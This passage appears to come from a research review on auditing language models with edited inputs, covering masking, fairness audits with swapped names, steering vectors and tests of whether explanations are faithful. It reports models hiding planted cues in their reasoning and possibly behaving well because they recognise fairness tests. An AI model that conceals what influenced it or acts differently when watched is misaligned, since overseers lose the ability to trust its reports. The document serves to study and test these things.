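Ten runs is a small sample for this purpose. Suppose 60% of a headline's articles lean right, and masking a word makes no difference. About 17% of samples would still have fewer than five right-leaning articles, so a 12-word headline would produce two false explanations on average. The method doesn't draw a fresh sample to confirm its findings.

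The masks may also have effects of their own. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, 8 of OLMo's 10 articles leaned right. Masking any one of five words, including "Trump" but also "to", reduced this to 0 or 1. Such large drops are unlikely to be due to chance. It seems more likely that the gap in the headline made OLMo write a different kind of text. The researchers could have tested this by adding underscores without hiding any words.

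Their follow-up test is better evidence. They collected the 20 words most overrepresented in explanations compared with headlines, then chose the 100 headlines with the most of these words from those they had not yet analysed. OLMo's articles for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines (p = .008). Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", reduced the share to 31.4%. This suggests that the wording matters and not just the topic, but they did not check whether replacing other words with synonyms would have had the same effect.

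The second case study looked at toxic outputs. OLMo produced them only 0.6% of the time over 1,000 prompts, so the researchers ran each prompt 100 times and lowered the threshold to 5 in 100. They then had a language model write new prompts that each contained five words from the explanations, and 3.0% of the outputs were toxic. Using five random words from the most toxic prompts instead gave 2.3%. The explanations may help people search for harmful behaviour, but their advantage over the simpler method was small.

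In the third study, the models continued stories from long prompts, and the method masked whole sentences to find the source of a negative tone. Paraphrasing the sentences it identified reduced OLMo's average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations. Goethals and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model may have made the sentences more cheerful. The comparison also somewhat understates the value of the explanations, because the random sentence was part of the explanation in 32% of cases.

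The method finds nothing if a model behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains. That can be useful, since it suggests the cause of the behavior lies in the model rather than the prompt.

### Models that explain their own decisions

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less work. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether overseers could rely on such self-explanations. They used small tables and turned each row into a description in words, because nobody can check every possible edit to ordinary text to find the smallest one that changes the model's answer.

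The seven models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned over $50,000, a house's area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it cost over $1.5 million, and a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they had heart disease. The table for each task contained every combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. Each model classified every case, so the researchers knew exactly which changes would flip its answer.

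They then asked each model to revise every case so that its own answer would change. In a separate test, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they would measure size. The table shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals, first without the size requirement and then with it.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 → 50 | 100 → 15 | 100 → 32 |
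| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 15 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 → 11 | 92 → 13 | 94 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 → 10 | 78 → 21 | 91 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 → 67 | 100 → 18 | 100 → 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 52 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 19 |
| o3 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 32 |
| Average | 97 → 36 | 96 → 20 | 98 → 27 |

When any change was allowed, the models nearly always flipped their answers, but they changed the inputs far more than necessary. On average, the valid counterfactuals overshot the closest one by 13% of the largest possible distance for income and by about 36% for the other two tasks. When o3 had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. An overseer learns almost nothing about o3 from such an extreme example.

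When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually changed too little. The counterfactuals that worked overshot the minimum by only about 2%, but many of these probably came from cases where almost any change would have been enough. The models found the exact minimum 15% of the time, compared with 3% in the first test.

In a blog post of the same title, Mayne gives an example of why both errors matter. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk, but would rate him as low risk at 110 or below. If the model gives 80 as a pressure that would change its rating, it is correct, but the answer gives little information about where the rating changes. If it gives a figure only slightly below 135, it is wrong, and a doctor might prescribe drugs that leave the rating unchanged.

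The researchers looked for simple explanations of the failures, but the pattern was the same with three other distance measures and with 20 different wordings of the request. Llama's decisions were also quite stable. Across 50 rewordings of the income question, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. The distance calculation was not the main obstacle either. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, identified the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time but still failed at the main task.

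This is probably because the models did not try to predict their own behaviour. None of 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning about house prices addressed how the model would answer the revised question, and many referred to some other model's decisions. Telling the model to predict its own answers for at least five candidate edits raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models need training to do this. Karvonen and colleagues have since trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, though they point out that one could simply run the model on the edited input.

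A more recent study appears more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families edit film reviews and short descriptions to flip the model's own classification. With a basic prompt that asked for minimal changes, the smallest Llama model succeeded on 3% of reviews and the largest on 82%. The smallest and largest Qwen models succeeded on 17% and 94%. Across both tasks, success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

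Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible, because most of the gains in the later study came from the smaller models, and the open models that Mayne and colleagues tested all had at least 27 billion parameters. In the later study, between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, success with the basic prompt went from 92% to 94% on reviews and from 95% to 94% on the other task.

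The higher success rates probably reflect easier tasks. A model can flip a film review's sentiment by replacing criticism with praise, even if it can't predict where its own decision changes. In a sample prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This removes all three complaints, though removing one might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original, but not whether smaller edits would have worked, so they may have missed the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found.

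The models were also asked to list the words behind a decision before editing the text. Of the three prompts compared, this one produced the closest edits in 15 of 20 settings, and the edits that best matched what people had marked as relevant in 15. But its edits did not consistently flip more answers. A self-explanation can therefore look more convincing to a person without being a better guide to what the model is sensitive to.

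These two studies used older models, and the strongest current models may do better. With any model, an overseer can treat the counterfactuals it writes as suggestions and test them by running them.

### Checks for a text edit

An edit meant to test one factor should change only that factor. An overseer can compare the two versions word by word and check whether the factor requires each difference. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to models that answer questions about medical scans. It edited the models' written reasoning rather than the input, but the same checks apply. Each edit had to change exactly one clinical detail, such as replacing "left" with "right". A language model made the edits and counted the changes, so it may have missed some edits that changed more than one detail.

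The edited text should also be fluent, since a model may react to broken grammar or a visible gap. Researchers usually measure fluency by how predictable the text is to another language model. But fluent text may not make sense as a whole. For example, if the edited hospital notes record a penicillin allergy but also list three courses of penicillin without any reaction, they contradict themselves even though each sentence is fluent.

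To check validity, the overseer should run the edit in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier answer does not influence the new one. If the output varies between runs, the overseer should run both versions enough times to compare how often the behaviour occurs. An edit found by a search needs a second set of runs, because the search may have picked it for a result that was due to chance.

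The output should also change in the way the edit implies. Bhowal and colleagues recorded the answer each edit implied and counted how often the model switched to it. As they put it, a coin flip could pass a test that only checks whether the answer changed. Checking for the implied answer is useful when many answers are possible, as with a diagnosis. But it adds nothing for a yes/no question, because any change leads to the only other answer, and nearly all the questions behind their main results are yes/no.

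For such questions, the best control is a paraphrase that keeps the facts the same, because it shows how often a change in wording alone changes the answer. Paraphrased reasoning changed the two medical models' answers in only 1.7% and 2.8% of cases. When the researchers presented the edited reasoning as evidence, the models moved to the implied answer in 33% and 56% of cases, so random variation and sensitivity to wording cannot explain most of the effect. The hospital could use the longer sentence about penicillin in the same way. If that sentence changed the model's advice as often as deleting "not" did, the deletion's effect would not be evidence that the model had taken the allergy into account.

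## Audits that swap one attribute in a realistic task

Deleting "not" from one patient's notes shows how a model handles that sentence. Regulators usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model that screens job applications treats women and men alike. The standard method is a paired-input audit. The auditor copies many applications, changes only a name or another sign of group membership in each copy, runs both versions through the model and compares the average outcomes.

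### The résumé experiment

Social scientists first used this design on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. They gave one résumé in each pair, chosen at random, a distinctively Black name such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name such as Emily Walsh.

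Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was as large as the estimated benefit of eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would have become suspicious, so the experiment could not show that any particular applicant lost an interview because of her name. It relied on random assignment, which makes the applications behind the two sets of names equally good on average. Auditors of language models can submit the same application under both names in separate conversations, so each pair is a true counterfactual input.

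### Repeating the experiment on language models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs, swapping White and Black names. Each model answered yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

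A pair adds to the gap only if its two versions get different answers. Write $b$ for the number of pairs in which only the White name got an interview, $c$ for the number in which only the Black name did, and $n$ for all pairs. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12%. If the names made no systematic difference, each of these 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and $b-c$ would typically differ from zero by about $\sqrt{1396}$, or 37, rather than 510. The audit had to be large because the gap is small. With 100 pairs, the standard error would have been about 2.4 points, more than the gap.

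### Adding realistic detail

The prompts in that audit gave only a few facts about the job and a brief profile of the applicant. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can look unbiased in a simple test and biased in a more realistic one. They put names signalling race and gender on 111 real résumés from information technology and asked models whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In the simple version, modelled on earlier studies, these instructions kept the gaps between groups to about 2 points or less.

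The realistic version added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

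Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The gap can't be large when a model rejects nearly everyone, so an auditor should check the overall acceptance rate before treating a small gap as a sign of fairness.

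Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' visible reasoning. In a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, the researchers also read its reasoning on the 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. They again found no mention of either. Some of those decisions might have changed on a rerun anyway, without any influence from race or gender. But random changes would not consistently favour the same groups, so an overseer who only read the reasoning would have missed a real influence.

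Removing names from résumés would not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps when the only signal of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that nine open models could often infer applicants' sociocultural background from the prose of résumés without names.

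### Audits of newer models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) audited three commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) on hiring, lending and medical triage. The audit changed only the applicant's name. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

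A result like this means little unless the audit could have detected a gap. To test this, the researchers added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 places as 0.08, but could not distinguish the smaller gap from zero. The audit would therefore detect a large bias but could miss one of about 0.10 places.

The models might also have behaved well because they recognised the test. When they had to rank four copies of one application that differed only in name, hobby or neighbourhood, they declared a tie every time. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time.

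The researchers therefore built a disguised version in which the four candidates differed in quality. Across many rankings, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. The models called only 2% of these requests fairness tests, and their rankings still showed no detectable gap. In hiring, an extended experiment ruled out a disadvantage for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places. The lending and triage results did not rule out a disadvantage larger than that.

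These prompts were minimal, and the models mostly answered without reasoning first, so the results don't show whether company details like those from 2025 would still produce gaps in current models.

An audit can easily go wrong if the names it compares are on different applications, as one of the robustness checks shows. After the researchers reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But in the smaller sample used for this check, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

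In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) varied patients' race and sex in 56 descriptions of people in pain. In their larger study, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and all differences in rated pain were smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker, since their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered much more than the patient's identity, and the share of responses that gave a White man the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on that choice.

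One recommendation is to measure the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. In work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a clinical agent changed its decisions about caution with controlled substances in 17.9% of reruns. If swapping the patient's name changed 18% of such decisions, that would be no evidence that the name mattered.

### Changing the concept inside the model

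Text swaps test only the signals that an auditor thought to write into the prompt. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, instead change how the model represents gender or race internally. To test gender, they first run masculine and feminine texts through the model and find a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates them. This direction is the steering vector $v$. They then remove explicit mentions of gender from each loan application and change the activations $h$ at one layer:

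$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\rho$ is the activations' existing component in that direction. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ makes the application neutral, and $\lambda$, which ranges from −1 to 1, sets how masculine or feminine it then becomes. The researchers fit a line to the outputs at 11 values of $\lambda$, and its slope measures the model's sensitivity to gender.

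The table shows the results for credit scoring, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the model rated men a worse credit risk than women. Each name belongs almost exclusively to men or to women. The two steering columns use vectors from different sets of texts.

| Model | Stated gender swapped | Names swapped | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
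| Ministral 8B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

For Llama, changing "male" to "female" in the application had almost no effect, but steering revealed a much larger dependence on gender. Swapping strongly gendered names also revealed most of this dependence, so a better text edit could have exposed the problem, but the steering result gave the researchers a reason to look for one. Changing the label may have had less effect because developers train models to respond carefully to explicit labels, a possibility Young and Matthews raise about race and sex in general.

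The results were harder to interpret when models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a quoted statement. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Steering the model towards its representation of Black speakers raised convictions by 20 points with one vector and 5 with another. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 15 points less often. The model's behaviour would therefore depend on which of these signals a case file contained.

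The method relies on a single direction capturing the concept and little else. A race vector built from dialect may also pick up formality, for example. In credit scoring, Cyberey and colleagues found that steering hardly changed the influence of other features, such as credit history, while adding names changed it more. But $\lambda$ may reach values that no real application would produce, as with the unrealistic edits to tabular data. The auditor needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

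Karvonen and Marks used a similar technique to reduce bias. They held the race and gender directions at a neutral midpoint while the model processed résumés, which brought the gaps in four open models below 2.5 points. This also worked when college affiliations signalled race, although the directions came from texts that signalled it in other ways. That is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges.

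### What a name carries

A critic could accept all these numbers and still deny that the audits measure the effect of race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that no experiment can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. She sees race as a social category created by slavery, segregation and unequal access to schools and jobs, so it affects what the rest of a résumé means. Suppose a Black and a White applicant both list a high school diploma. An employer who knows that segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known White school, but the employer might then make other assumptions.

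*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) uses the example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade-point average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His White counterpart could be a student at the same school with the same average, or one with a 3.9 to reflect the average gap between Black and White students there. The counterpart could also be a student with a 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby. Résumé audits usually choose the first option, but the data alone can't show that this is the right comparison.

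Names raise the same difficulty, because they also suggest a person's class, age and background. The usual reply is that an audit measures the effect of the signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their results are about how names sound. They also checked whether employers were reacting to class. A name's callback rate had little relation to the education of mothers who chose it, and a better address did not help Black applicants more than White ones.

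This reply works better for models than for employers, because the auditor knows that nothing else in the input changed. If a model values a diploma less because the name above it is Jamal, the name caused that lower valuation too. An audit can therefore establish that a model's decisions depend on names, but whether that dependence is racial discrimination is a separate question. Kohler-Hausmann considers audits valuable, but thinks we recognise a gap as discrimination because we judge that these applicants morally deserve equal treatment, not because the study has isolated race.

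The results also depend on how an audit signals the attribute. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others suggested a bias against them.

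The researchers also measured how each signal shifted a model's answers compared with a prompt that had no signal. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, compared with about 0.66 for shifts within the same group when the type of signal differed. The format may explain part of this, since every name appeared in a note about the user that the original prompt lacked.

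*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions. Besides name, title and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. Auditors can sometimes separate the effects of such signals.

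In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording and the identity details separately. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where these identity details had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to the applicant's name would have overstated the name's effect.

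### Averages and individual cases

Averaging over many pairs can reveal a small but consistent preference, and which group it favours, because random differences mostly cancel out. Someone who tested GPT-3.5 on only one application might have picked one of the 443 pairs in which only the Black name got an interview, and concluded the opposite of what the full audit found.

An average gap can hide effects that cancel out. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.0 percentage points and gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). These figures imply that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. If the pairs had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, even though about one decision in seven still differed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a shift in the average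 and a change in the spread of outcomes can be different forms of unfairness. To find out how many of these differences were due to the names, an auditor would also have to rerun the applications with nothing changed.

A rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision needs evidence about her own case. She can't tell from an average gap of 2 points whether her name made a difference. If the model repeatedly rejects her application and repeatedly accepts a copy with another name, she knows that it did. She should also try several names from each group, because the model may be reacting to one particular name.

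## Testing models' explanations against edited inputs

Suppose a rejected applicant asks the model why it turned her down, and the explanation it gives is that she had too little work experience. An auditor can add three years of experience to a copy of her application and run it again. If the model still rejects her, the explanation is in doubt, although some other weakness might have been enough for a rejection on its own. The auditor can also test factors the explanation leaves out, such as her name. If the model accepts the original application when only the name is changed, the explanation omitted something that mattered.

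Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its output. They can't look up the true reasons directly in a language model, so many tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with how edits to the input change the output.

### Planted cues

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced one of the most common tests. They added misleading hints to prompts, for example by arranging sample questions so that the correct answer always came in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the hints, but their explanations did not mention the hints.

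Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied this design to models that reason at length before they answer. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. In one example, the model correctly answered that the Mississippian culture were the temple-mound builders.
2. Ask again with a planted cue, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the Hohokam.
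3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Have another language model judge whether the written reasoning admits that the cue changed the answer. Merely repeating the professor's opinion is not enough.

One response to this question noted that the Mississippian culture seemed to fit best, but deferred to the professor. Another wrongly associated the Hohokam with temple mounds and never mentioned the professor.

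An advantage of this design is that the researchers usually know what changed the answer, because they added the cue themselves. Some uncertainty remains because models also switched answers at random 1% to 5% of the time. The cues typically made the reasoning models switch 10% to 30% of the time, so a few of the responses that didn't mention the cue may have been accurate.

When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged this 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but not the reasoning training, did so 7% of the time. The Qwen and Gemini reasoning models reached 47% and 68%, and no model without reasoning training exceeded 13%. The rates depended heavily on the cue. When black squares marked the suggested answer, the three reasoning models acknowledged them in only 17% to 35% of cases. When models switched answers after a user objected and asked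 "Are you sure?", they almost never acknowledged that the objection had caused the switch.

Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary training discourages models from admitting that a cue influenced them. When they asked GPT-4o to score responses, as a reward model does during training, it preferred those that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models developers actually used.

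*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of cue. Among answers that a cue influenced, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

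Which text an overseer reads also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading cue, and found no acknowledgment in either place in 11.8% of them. Reading only the final answers would have missed more than half of the influenced cases. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognised, but final answers may also omit cues because they are summaries.

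### Whether silence is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a cue without being false, because any explanation compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences. They tested three small models, whose reasoning omitted the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced the answer. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the cue.

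They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. For black squares and cues in the prompt's metadata, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because 16 responses that each had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. An overseer who read only one response would miss the cue 87% of the time. The objection does show that we should not treat every omission as a false account. But the response about the Hohokam supported its answer with an invented fact, and lengthening the argument would not have made it accurate.

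### Inserting a single word

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted one random adjective or adverb into a question. This edit is more neutral than a planted cue, which pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the added word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. The questions tested common sense or asked whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers kept only the 5% of edits that another language model rated most natural, and used 20,000 edits for each of three datasets.

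They tested 62 models from eight families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, which only continue a text, so the prompts included human-written explanations for the models to imitate. The other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which developers had trained further to follow requests.

An earlier test had counted how often explanations mentioned the words that changed an answer. A model could get a perfect score on that test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted mentions of words that made no difference. Their score is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it:

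$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The explanations mentioned $a$ of the words that changed the answer and omitted $b$. They mentioned $c$ of the words that did not change it and omitted $d$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 60 of these and 180 of the other 900. The earlier test would give a score of 60%, but the correlation is only 0.28.

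Larger models tended to score higher. In the Qwen 2.5 family, they mentioned more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that did not. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than pretrained ones on one dataset and lower on another. Differences in length could explain much of this, since longer explanations mention more words of both kinds. Asking instruction-tuned models for shorter explanations mostly led them to mention fewer irrelevant words but omit more that mattered, and asking for longer ones mostly did the reverse. Pretrained models of the same size often did about as well overall.

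This trend may not mean that larger models know more about themselves. Siegel and colleagues point out that capable models may solve such questions the same way people do. If so, a model that gives the reason a person would give would often be right by coincidence. Such explanations would not help in the cases overseers worry about most, where people would reject the model's real reason. The scoring is also crude, because it misses synonyms and gives credit for mentioning a word even if the explanation calls it irrelevant.

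### Predicting the model's next answer

Counterfactual simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on edited inputs, so it depends on what the explanation claims. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it is not. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, yet it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

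To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. For factual questions, people then worked out which answer the explanation implied and set aside questions for which it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of them, the explanation's precision is 83%.

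Generality measures how varied those questions are, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. The explanation "humans don't eat meat" would apply to more varied questions than "Muslims don't eat pork." A broad explanation can still be wrong, and the researchers found almost no correlation between generality and precision.

On yes/no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations that people found more plausible were hardly more precise (the correlation was about 0.01). Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make those explanations better guides to the models' behaviour.

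One weakness of precision is that the observer might have predicted the same answers without the explanation. Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore have the observer predict twice, first from the original question, the model's answer and the edited question, and then with the explanation as well.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this comparison to define normalised simulatability gain (NSG). If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, then

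$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

For GPT-5.2, average accuracy was 72.5% without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations added 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG was 34.7%. A score of 0 means explanations didn't change accuracy, and a negative score means they lowered it.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For most subjects, the researchers paired each case with a real one that differed in at most two features, rather than writing an edited version. This keeps the inputs realistic, but when a pair differs in two features, the researchers can't tell which one changed the answer. Five language models served as observers, and four of them were also among the 18.

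Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. The average NSG varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. Some smaller models' explanations of moral choices made the predictions worse. Mayne's earlier study of models that write their own counterfactuals had much less favourable results.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The observers would have got some of these cases wrong anyway, so the explanations caused only some of the mistakes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, again killing the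 men.

Most of the improvement came from information that another capable model could also supply. The researchers replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and across the five families the substitutes kept roughly 90% of the gain. A model's own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is evidence of some self-knowledge.

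The gain also depended on the observer. The two most accurate observers gained about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three, so an overseer with a stronger model might gain less. Without explanations, observers too often expected the answer to change, and the explanations partly corrected this.

### Help for human observers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked whether explanations can help people even when unfaithful. They had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the questions a second time. Even so, an overseer who reads explanations without testing them could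 become much more confident but hardly more accurate.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question, but misled some people into abandoning a correct prediction when they contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer.

Language models gained much more from the explanations than people did, by about 30 points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. Because these observers could decline to guess, some of the gain may come from guessing more often. People gained 6 points on questions with added context, but nothing on average on questions that language models had written freely.

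Hong and Roth did not determine which explanations were unfaithful, so their results can't show that an unfaithful one helped. But an unfaithful explanation could help in principle. A model might invent a sensible reason after reaching its answer, and if its other answers usually fit that reason, the explanation would still help an observer predict them.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The table shows what each study changed and measured.

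| Study | Change to the input | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion added | How often the reasoning admits its influence | 47% to 68% for reasoning models |
| Young | One of six cues added | How often the reasoning acknowledges the cue | 40% to 90% |
| Siegel and colleagues | One word inserted | Whether explanations mention influential words more than others | Higher scores for larger models |
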